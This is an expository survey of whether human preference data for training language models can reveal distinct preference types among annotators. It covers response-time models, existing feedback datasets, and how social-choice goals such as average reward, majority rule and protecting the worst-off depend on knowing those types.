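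Five annotators are too few to reveal the types in a population, and the calibration method would remove some differences between people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying a person's utilities by a constant does not change that person's preferences. This makes wealthy and poor annotators comparable, but it also makes someone who cares deeply about every difference look the same as someone who hardly cares about any. A developer who wants to average preferences across people would need to tell them apart.

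### Response times

Response times are easy to record. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times could serve as strength labels without asking people to rate anything. In the usual model, the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one response or the other until the total reaches a boundary, $b$ or $-b$, and then chooses. The average speed of accumulation, $v$, is the difference in utility between the responses. The choice alone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with probability $\sigma(2bv)$.

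Suppose that $b=1$, that 70% of people slightly prefer the shorter of two responses ($v=0.5$), and that 30% strongly prefer the longer one ($v=-2$). The shorter response wins 52% of the comparisons, although the average $v$ is $-0.25$, which favours the longer one. Decision times reflect the difference in strength, averaging 0.92 time units for people with the weak preference and 0.48 for people with the strong one.

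Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the average preference can be recovered from one timed choice per anonymous person. Each choice counts as $+1$ or $-1$ times a weight that depends on the response time. With a boundary of $b=1$, the weight is 3 for a choice made after a quarter of a time unit and 0.16 after a full unit. The weighted choices average to the mean of $v$, whatever its distribution. An earlier method, in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), gives fast-converging estimates in the same model. The 2026 paper also estimates an unknown boundary from the response times, if everyone has the same one.

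Echenique and colleagues set out to estimate only the average, but their model implies that the data contain more. The probability density of making choice $z=\pm1$ at time $t$ is

$$\tfrac12 f_0(t)\,E\big[e^{zbV}e^{-V^2t/2}\big],$$

where $V$ is the preference of a randomly chosen person and $f_0$ is the distribution of times for someone with no preference. Strong preferences make the expectation fall quickly as $t$ grows, and weak ones make it fall slowly. The exact curve therefore determines how common each strength is, and comparing the curves for the two choices shows how many people of that strength lean each way.

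One choice per person, with its response time, thus identifies the whole distribution of preferences on a pair. If rewards are linear and the attributes vary in every direction, the Cramér-Wold theorem extends this to the whole mixture. In the test populations, if each point on the rating scale equals half a unit of $v$ and $b=1$, people in population 2 take about 13% longer on average to choose between A and C. Separating many strengths would be much harder, because different sums of similar decaying curves look nearly alike.

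A common boundary matters as much here as a common scale does for ratings. Someone with twice the boundary and half the preference makes the same choices with the same probabilities but takes four times as long. A cautious person therefore looks almost indifferent, and a mixture fitted to response times could contain a "weak preference" type made up of careful readers. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries vary, their boundary estimate approaches that of the least cautious people in the population. Real differences in speed are plausible, since *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) sorted decision makers into three groups and found that their overall response times differed significantly.

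Reading adds a further delay. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract reading time if it is the same for everyone, but they leave reading times that vary between people to future work. AI responses can run to several paragraphs, so reading them could easily take longer than deciding.

Their test on real data avoided most of these problems. It used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of preferences fitted separately to each person, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method with response times reached about 0.998, while the method without them levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times did improve the estimate, but only slightly, and choosing between two sums of money takes very little reading.

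*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a common boundary by comparing response times only within each annotator's answers. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. However, it needs several answers linked to the same annotator, and linked answers can reveal types without any response times.

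Response times did not help on real judgements of AI responses. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four judgements of each pair of responses, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. They suggest that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Labels of "slightly" or "clearly" better raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

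Agreement between annotators was the signal that worked best, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. It is a reasonable measure of preference strength if all annotators have the same preferences and differ only by noise. But if half of them strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, they will split evenly, and the method will train the reward model as if nobody cared much about length.

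## What existing preference datasets record

To apply these results to a real dataset, an analyst needs to know how many responses each person saw, what kind of answer they gave, how many answers the published data link to each person, and how many people judged the same responses.

Two collections from 2022 set the pattern for training chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release the rankings with the paper, but Anthropic released its comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, known as HH, in which a person picks the better of two responses. In UltraFeedback, a later dataset, the responses were scored by GPT-4 rather than by people, so the "types" that MoPLEx found in it are scoring criteria, not groups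 of people.

Several newer datasets support *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to build AI systems that suit people with different values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and profile for one of its 1,500 participants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset released by Meta in which paid annotators in five countries chose the best of four responses. In OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people ranked four responses to contested prompts. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) records what Xbox users chose in interactive stories that offer about four ways to continue.

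Two other sources were not designed to study preference types. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 of these conversations from April to July 2025. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes MultiPref, the set of 10,000 pairs on which Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times.

| Dataset | Responses shown | Answer | Answers linked to one person | People per item |
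|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2 | Better one | None | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | Scores from GPT-4 | No people | No people |
| PRISM | Up to 4 | Score for each | 19 (median) | 1 |
| MultiPref | 2 | Better one, with strength | About 176 (mean) | 4 |
| LMArena | 2 | Better one, or a tie | Fewer than 3 votes per IP address in 2023 | Almost always 1 |
| Community Alignment | 4 | Best one | 67 (median) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
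| CoVal | 4 | Ranking, with ties | About 18 (mean) | About 17 (mean) |
| Rushes | Usually 4 | Preferred one | About 5 (mean) | About 1,900 for a game's first choice, fewer later |

### HH, without rater identifiers

HH has 169,352 comparisons, but each prompt has only one pair of responses, judged by one person. The theorem on two Bradley-Terry types assumes exact frequencies for all ten pairs among five responses. An analyst cannot estimate even one of these frequencies from a single judgment per pair. More data of the same kind would not help, because each new comparison brings a new pair of responses.

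The analyst therefore has to assume that preferences depend on features, such as length or caution, and that each person gives these features the same weights $\beta$ on every prompt. All the comparisons then provide information about $\beta$, but as shown for pooled pairs, they determine only the difference between the density of people at $\beta$ and at $-\beta$.

If the features vary widely enough, HH could in principle reveal two types that differ without being exact opposites, such as one that mostly wants caution and another that mostly wants detail. But, as in the earlier 60/40 example, it could not show whether cautious answers annoy a large minority or hardly anyone, which matters for a dataset about harmlessness.

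A fitted type might not correspond to a group of people. HH combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, so a two-type model could recover the two tasks instead. HH also had few raters. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 115 people contributed, and 28 of them gave most of the answers. If a type makes up 30% of a large population, its share among 28 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so even an analyst who knew every rater's type would learn little about the type's share among users.

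*MixDPO* (2026) compares training methods on datasets with different amounts of observable disagreement and notes that HH has no subgroup or demographic labels. The raters may still have disagreed, but HH has only one judgement per prompt and no rater identifiers, so it can't be used to directly measure how often two people disagree or how often one person is inconsistent.

### Community Alignment, with rater identifiers

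Community Alignment has 233,319 choices from 3,603 people. On a shared prompt, everyone picks from the same four responses, which gives three independent frequencies. A mixture of two Plackett-Luce types over four responses has seven unknowns, and nobody chooses from smaller subsets of the four, so one prompt cannot identify the mixture.

In theory, the identifiers make up for this. A choice among four responses has four possible outcomes, like a rating on a four-level scale. If the same people answer three shared prompts, the theorem by Allman and colleagues therefore applies to mixtures of up to five types.

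In practice, too few people answered the same prompts. The five countries average about 720 annotators each. If ten of a country's 720 annotators, picked at random, answer each shared prompt, the expected number who answer both of any two given prompts is $10\times10/720$, or about 0.14. Some prompts have more than ten raters, but a table of the joint answers to three prompts would usually be empty. Analysing the prompts separately doesn't work either, because with two types, every prompt adds six unknown choice probabilities and may add only ten answers.

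Features again allow the analyst to combine prompts, and here they achieve more than in HH. With 67 linked choices per person, even two types with exactly opposite weights are identifiable, because people who choose the cautious response once will tend to choose it again. The assumptions about features then have to carry most of the inference:

- A person's weights must stay the same across topics. Someone who wants a religious reply when grieving may not want one when planning a holiday.
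- The features must include whatever people disagree about. If they leave out humour, two types that differ only in their taste for jokes will look identical.
- The prompts a person answers must not depend on their type. Annotators wrote all the prompts after the first turn of each conversation, so religious and secular people may have asked about different things.

The identifiers also cannot recover preferences that never affect a choice, such as which refusal someone in the test populations prefers. To learn that, a developer would have to show the same people a set containing only refusals.

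### Datasets with almost no shared prompts

PRISM depends even more heavily on features. It has identifiers, but participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else judged the responses, so there is no shared list for the theorems to apply to. After the first turn of a conversation, the responses also came from whichever model the person had preferred at the start. The responses a person compares therefore depend on their preferences, which the theorem on best-of-$n$ choices does not allow.

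LMArena also has few shared prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 LMArena votes, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Linking each visitor's votes would add little for most visitors, because identifying even two types requires three linked answers per person if the analyst assumes nothing else about the types. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in its first three months, or 2.8 votes per address.

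An analyst could instead treat the models as the fixed list. The site had by then collected roughly 53,000 votes on 22 models, an average of about 230 votes for each of the 231 pairs. Two Bradley-Terry types over 22 items are generically identifiable from pooled pairs. But a model's chance of winning depends on the prompt. If programmers mostly ask for code, a fitted "type" may reflect a kind of question rather than a kind of person. The discrepancies that reveal types are also small. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the observed frequency differed from the single-type prediction by five percentage points, while the standard error with 230 votes is about 3.3 points.

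Later releases have the same problem. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected over 24,000 paired conversations with models that can search the web, and about 12,000 votes on them, for *Search Arena*. Arena, as the site is now called, has published its leaderboard history, which contains pooled rankings of models. These rankings can show that the best model for coding differs from the best one for other tasks, but not whether people disagree about the same task.

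### Rankings and stories

CoVal comes closest to the format the theorems support, because its participants ranked sets of four responses, and such rankings strictly identify a mixture of two Plackett-Luce types. Each participant ranked responses to up to 20 prompts, so an analyst can check whether the same people differ from one prompt to the next. Participants ranked every set twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. An analyst who mixed the two rankings could mistake a difference between the questions for a difference between types.

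However, the average prompt has only 17 rankings, and four responses can be ranked in 24 ways even without ties. When 15 people ranked four answers about the fall of the Berlin Wall by what would be best for the world, they gave 12 different rankings. Ten of the 15 rankings contained a tie, which the basic Plackett-Luce model does not allow. These data cannot show whether there are two types, five types or one very noisy type. At least one CoVal prompt has about 1,000 rankings, enough to estimate the frequency of any ranking with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Types found on one prompt would still need checking on others.

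Rushes has far more people per item, and each person picks one of about four options. But each choice determines which scene comes next, so players who choose differently can face different questions afterward. Suppose players can fight a guard or talk to him. Those who fight then choose how to escape, while those who talk choose what to say.

Within one playthrough, a single type can therefore match the data exactly, however many types there really are. If that type chooses each option with the frequency observed at that scene, its probability of taking any path is the product of the frequencies along it, which equals the share of players who took that path. An analyst can find evidence of more than one type only by comparing what people do in different games or on a replay, or by assuming that options in different scenes share features. The average player tried 1.4 games, and 195 people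 played all six.

### Responses that are too similar

The theorem on best-of-$n$ choices requires responses to vary in every direction that matters to people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether language models' responses meet this requirement, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

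Developers usually draw several responses independently from one or more models. The researchers drew sets of four this way for everyday prompts. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If every response in a set is secular, people's choices can't show how many would have preferred a religious one, regardless of the feedback format or the number of identifiers.

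The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such sets. GPT-4o labelled responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer traditional values. It beat the untrained model 56% of the time when trained on PRISM's original responses, and 81% of the time when trained on the more diverse ones. Community Alignment uses diverse responses for this reason. Because GPT-4o applied a fixed preference, the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but does not measure how common the preference is among people.

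### How much people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* also examines HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. In 24% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The paper traces disagreements to underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and annotator errors. Disagreements over style and refusals could reflect lasting preferences, like those in the test populations, but a developer should deal with an unclear prompt by asking what the user meant.

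Random rater error alone could produce the 24% figure, so it does not show that preference types exist. If four raters all prefer the same response but each independently gives the wrong answer 7% of the time, they will disagree on about 25% of pairs. To separate lasting disagreement from such errors, researchers need to ask the same person the same question again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people chose between responses that used a chatbot's memories of the user. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 59% when they had originally called one response only slightly better. If every mismatch was a reversal rather than a tie, and the two answers to each comparison were independent, people gave their more likely answer at most 80% of the time on average, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Even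 someone who knew each person's type could then predict their answers with at most 80% accuracy. With only ten participants, this estimate is rough at best, but it suggests that much everyday disagreement could be noise.

The largest measurement of differences between people comes from the survey that preceded Community Alignment. In nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people each chose a response to 20 of 60 prompts. Every prompt had four responses, one from each end of a value dimension, one balanced, and one a model's default. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left out choices of the default response, scored the rest 0, 0.5 or 1 along the dimension, and averaged each person's scores. The averages varied widely within every country but formed a single peak near the balanced position rather than separate clusters.

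A single peak fits a continuum of values better than a few sharply separated types, but it does not rule out types. About 70% of the prompts covered the two dimensions, so each person made roughly seven relevant choices per dimension. An average of seven choices has a standard error of about 0.15, so two equally common types with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 would blend into one peak. The same noise would spread out the scores of people with identical preferences, which makes lasting differences look larger than they are. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

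### Predicting the same people's new answers

A fitted type is useful to a developer only if it helps predict its members' next choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They took numerical features of each response from an existing reward model and gave each person a set of weights on these features, with one part shared by everyone and one personal part. They then predicted held-out choices with and without the personal part. The method does not sort people into types, but if a few types differed along these features, the personal parts should have captured those differences.

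The Community Alignment analysis used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices. Fitting the shared weights raised this by three percentage points, but adding the personal weights changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The 37 people with at least 250 pairs showed no gain either. For new people, personal weights fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and those fitted to larger samples of up to 50 pairs never beat the shared weights. In PRISM, where people had far fewer pairs, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's.

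Eldagla and colleagues also checked that the method could find personal preferences where they existed. They simulated 60 people with different tastes, and each person's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. When they added an artificial preference to PRISM's response features, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data per person to detect a strong preference.

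These controls don't rule out the possibility that real preferences depend on details the features leave out. The researchers put the artificial preference directly into the features, so the method was certain to have access to it. The features came from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, and such training does little to preserve details on which people disagree. The null result is good evidence against large, stable differences along these features, but weaker evidence against preference types in general.

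Xu and colleagues found a small gain from modelling individual tastes in Rushes. They trained on the first 80% of each player's choices and predicted the rest. They used matrix factorisation, a method from recommender systems that assigns hidden tastes to each person. It was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 36.4% for always picking the most popular option, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The gain came entirely from people who had played one game (38.4% against 35.2%). For those who had played two or more, picking the most popular option did better (37.8% against 36.8%).

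If players had lasting types, we would expect the opposite pattern, because people who play more games reveal more about their tastes. For someone who has played one game once, the current scene already encodes every earlier choice, so the gain could reflect where players are in the story. When the only history came from other games, accuracy fell to 29.1%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences depend strongly on context, although the choices being predicted may also have been harder.

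CoVal's follow-up study also collected new answers from the same people, but for another purpose. Participants had written and rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues combined these into a score for responses. Later, 685 of the original participants ranked three responses, two of them new, to prompts they had seen before. They ranked the higher-scoring response above the other in a little over 60% of pairs, and 297 people who were not in the first study did so about as often. The score pools everyone's criteria, so this shows that the crowd's average preferences carry over to new responses and new people. An analyst could test preference types on the returning participants by fitting the types to their original rankings and predicting each person's later ones.

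## Which alignment goals need the types to be known

Failing to identify the types matters only when populations that produce the same data require different behaviour from the model, and that depends on the developer's goal. Suppose everyone in both test populations scores the four responses 9, 7, 4 and 2, from their favourite to their least favourite, and all users must get the same response to a single prompt. Each response then has the same average score and the same lowest score in both populations, so the developer doesn't need to know which population is real. The developer would need to know this to personalise responses.

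| Goal | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority on each pair | Pooled pair frequencies |
| Maximise the average win rate | Pooled pair frequencies |
| Maximise average reward | Each response's average reward, in a unit common to everyone |
| Protect the worst-off type | Each type's rewards, with a common unit and a common zero, but not the shares |
| Give responses in proportion to the people who like them best | How many people rank each response first |
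| Personalise | Each user's own preferences, or how one preference predicts another |

### Majorities and win rates

Standard training already optimizes for one of these goals, whether or not the developer chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a response's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

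Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that shows why. At the best fit, the observed average win rate $W(x)$ of every response $x$ satisfies

$$W(x)=\lambda\,r(x)+\frac1m\sum_y\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large rewards. The right-hand side rises with $r(x)$, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. The types affect the result only through the pair frequencies.

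The response with the highest average win rate may not be the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so it is the *Condorcet winner*, the response that wins every head-to-head vote. But B has a higher average win rate, 70%, because it beats A 40% of the time and C every time. Standard training therefore gives B the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats this as a known failure of Borda count. A developer who wants the majority's choice can use *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This method also needs only pair frequencies.

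Both rules still depend on who answers. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) simulates two groups that should count equally, but one supplies twice as many comparisons, which changes the Condorcet winner.

Borda count also depends on how often people see each response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types. One type gives three responses the rewards 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. Standard training also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the responses shown, but ranks the first response highest when the third makes up 4%. The paper also estimates rewards for political groups from 1,519 survey questions. In 20% of the questions, showing some options more often than others could change the Borda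 order.

### Same pairs, different best response

Average reward can disagree with both rules because it depends on how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The information bothers these users only slightly, but it matters a great deal to the minority. Standard training leaves it out, even though including it gives a higher average reward.

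Pooled pairs cannot always reveal when this happens. For example, suppose a fifth of people in population P badly need the brief answer about mixing two medicines (A), and the rest slightly prefer the long one (B). In population Q, a fifth badly need B, and the rest slightly prefer A. The rewards below are relative to getting no answer, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Share | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chooses A over B |
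|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 20% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Population P | 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Population Q | 20% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2% |
| Population Q | 80% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

Pooled answers split 50-50 in both populations. In P, the average reward is 1.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so a developer who maximises average reward should give A. The lowest reward any type gets in P is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so a developer who protects the worst-off type should give B. In Q, the first developer should give B and the second should give A.

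A reward model trained on either population would score A and B almost equally, and sampling error would determine which scored higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later training of the language model can magnify such errors, because a small gap in reward can greatly change how often the model gives each response.

### How much average reward can suffer

Several theorems show that this problem is general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people choose without noise, no deterministic method can order responses by average reward in every population. Procaccia and colleagues show that the problem remains with Bradley-Terry noise. For any method, they find two equally common types whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from the method's output. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous noise model.

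This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If everyone chooses the first of two responses 75% of the time, the average gap in reward is 1.1. If half the people choose it 99.99% of the time and the other half are almost indifferent, the pooled rate is still 75%, but the average gap is about 4.6. When two types are equally common, the pooled majority on a single pair still favours the response with the higher average reward. When their shares are unequal, as in P and Q, the majority can favour the response with the lower average reward.

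Procaccia and colleagues point out that their theorem does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' positive result for two Bradley-Terry types, a result that requires more responses. Where that result applies, a developer can recover the types and average their rewards, though the practical weaknesses described earlier remain.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose. They use utilities between 0 and 1 and a number $\kappa$ for how consistently people choose. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$. With one comparison per person and many responses, no method can guarantee that the best achievable average utility is less than

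$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

times what it delivers. For $\kappa=5$, when that person picks the better response 99.3% of the time, the factor is about 2.5. For $\kappa=10$ it is 5.

The proof uses the same idea as P and Q. A small minority values one response highly, and the majority slightly prefers all the others. With suitable group sizes, every pair of responses splits 50-50, so a method can find that response only by luck.

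Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee, while standard training has a worse one. Standard training's loss factor can grow roughly in proportion to $\kappa$ when the model can change freely, and exponentially when training must keep it close to the starting model. These are worst cases, so real chatbots may lose less, but even unlimited data would not rule out losses this large.

Linked answers remove the barrier only for methods that sometimes go against majorities. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to people who answer several comparisons. The extended bound applies to every method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others in head-to-head votes. Such a response can have the highest average utility if the few people who want it want it strongly enough.

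### An assumption in place of the types

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training orders responses by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally distributed across responses. This is a strong assumption, because people who like one short answer more than average usually like other short answers too.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) allows such links but assumes that preferences are symmetric around the average, so for every group that likes something more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. These deviations cancel in the pooled choices, so the majority on every pair favours the response with the higher average reward. A developer who accepts this assumption can maximise average reward by following majorities, without finding any types.

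Their estimator therefore chooses the reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, and ignores how lopsided the choices are for each pair. Standard training also tries to match how often each option is chosen, which gives people with strong, consistent preferences too little influence. However, their estimator learns more slowly. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

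The test used 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from the survey answers of real Americans. Compared with standard training, the estimator reduced disagreement with the average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%, even though the simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric. It also did better than EM with two, three or five types, although EM was given information about which answers came from the same person. According to the ICML 2026 summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the estimator also predicts preferences more accurately than standard training on real feedback datasets. Predicting choices well is weaker evidence about average reward, which nobody can observe in such data.

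A symmetric distribution poorly describes a population in which a small group has an intense need. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a population in which 70% of people value a response at 1 relative to the alternative, and 30% value it at −3 or less. The average value is negative, but standard training ranks the response above the alternative. Their own estimator would do the same, because the response wins at least 51% of pooled comparisons.

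### What information about annotators adds

Shirali and colleagues ask how far a little information about annotators would help a developer who wants to maximise average reward. Ordinary DPO treats the pooled choice probability as if it came from one person with the average preference. If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between two responses for a random person, and $\bar\Delta$ is its average, a better approximation is

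$$E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

A developer cannot determine the variance from pooled data, but can estimate it from pairs of answers from the same person. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on three simulated types. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle type's preferred responses, although responses near the two outer types' favourites had a higher average reward. The corrected version favoured those higher-average responses.

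The correction cannot separate P from Q. If each person compares A with B twice, 31% choose A both times, 31% choose B both times and 38% choose each once, in both populations. A third answer from each person distinguishes the populations, since 23% of people choose A all three times in P and 19% in Q.

With the most informative data, in which someone of every type judges every comparison, average reward is recoverable for equally common types. For Bradley-Terry types, the odds that everyone picks the second response rather than everyone picking the first are

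$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s difference in reward. The unanimous comparisons therefore reveal the sum of the types' preferences, and DPO can train on them after a change of scale.

Using only unanimous comparisons discards a lot of data. If two types choose the second response 90% of the time and a third chooses it 10% of the time, all three agree on only 9% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a training loss of this direct kind can find the best policy for average reward only if it ignores every comparison with any disagreement. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this takes more training and storage.

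They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous comparisons raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. They built this dataset by redrawing the three types' answers to each comparison until all three agreed, so the result does not account for comparisons that would be discarded because the types disagree. The developer must also know each annotator's type before collecting the data.

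### Protecting the worst-off

Knowing each type's choices perfectly is not enough to protect the worst-off type, because a type's choices depend only on the differences between its rewards. If the 80% group in population P valued both answers 1 point more, nobody's choices would change, but the lowest reward would be 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so the developer should give A instead of B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this ambiguity.

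The developer therefore has to choose a common zero. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a random choice between two responses as the zero and measures how much better or worse off the model leaves each person. The paper fits separate preferences for 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and compares several ways of combining them. Both maximising average reward and standard training left some annotators worse off than random choice. Setting a minimum for everyone prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because of a small number of annotators.

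Some of those annotators may appear to differ only because of statistical noise. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve predictions of new choices in the same dataset, though they used different features and fewer people. If the fitted differences are unstable, guaranteeing a minimum for everyone could lower average reward to protect preferences that nobody holds.

Protecting the worst-off across several prompts also requires knowing which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose the model must answer one question and refuse another. In population 1, a brief answer and a brief refusal give half the people $9+4=13$ points and the other half $7+2=9$, while a brief answer and a long refusal give everyone 11. In population 2, a brief answer gives everyone 11 when paired with a brief refusal, but gives half the people 13 and the other half 9 when paired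 with a long one. Both options average 11 points in both populations, so only a developer who cares about the worst-off needs to tell the populations apart.

### Doing without the types

Some researchers argue that a model can reflect disagreement without recovering the types behind it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour the first equals the share of people who do. They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however varied the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, so they add functions one at a time, each trained on the errors that remain.

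On four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single function that picks one response from each pair could. This is a fairly weak test, because such a function predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. A single Bradley-Terry model would be harder to beat, because it can predict split votes.

Calibration guarantees the right amount of disagreement on each pair, but not the right combinations of opinions. An ensemble with one function for each type in population 1 is also perfectly calibrated for population 2. This does no harm in the test populations if the developer samples a function at random for each prompt. But Halpern and colleagues also suggest letting users pick the function that suits them. A user in population 2 who picked the function that favors short answers would get short refusals, the opposite of what they want.

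Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble can also misrepresent people's favourites when there are more than two responses. If half the people rank three responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, every pair splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. If half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, every pair still splits evenly, but half the people rank B first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with this uncertainty directly. They want a model to give each response in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. Pairs do not determine that share, but they limit it. Everyone whose favourite is $i$ prefers it to each rival, so the share cannot exceed

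$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\text{ beats }j).$$

Their policy gives each response with probability $u_i/\sum_j u_j$. In the three-response example, every limit is one half, so the model gives each response a third of the time. A response that half the people like best gets two thirds of its proportional share. No method that uses only pairs can guarantee more here, since any two of the three responses could be the favourites. In the test populations, the limits are one half for A and B and zero for C and D, so the policy is exactly proportional in both populations.

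The proportional policy gives up majority rule, because proportionality conflicts with it whenever a response wins every head-to-head vote without being everybody's favourite. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the policy gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while standard training gave some films nothing. Standard training's choice beat a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional policy. Because proportionality counts only first places, the policy can often give a response that most people rank last.

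### Learning from the user instead

Even for personalisation, which seems to need the types most, a developer can learn what a user likes from the user's later choices instead of using the types to predict it from earlier ones. In either test population, a single choice between C and D reveals which refusal a user prefers. If people misclick 10% of the time, the majority of three such choices will be right 97% of the time.

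On this view, knowing the population's preference types only saves time with new users. If users' length preferences are strongly correlated across ten topics, a developer who knows this can ask about one topic instead of ten. The time saved is small for someone who uses an assistant every day, and a wrong set of types could make early guesses worse than a neutral default. A developer who learns from each user can also notice when preferences change.

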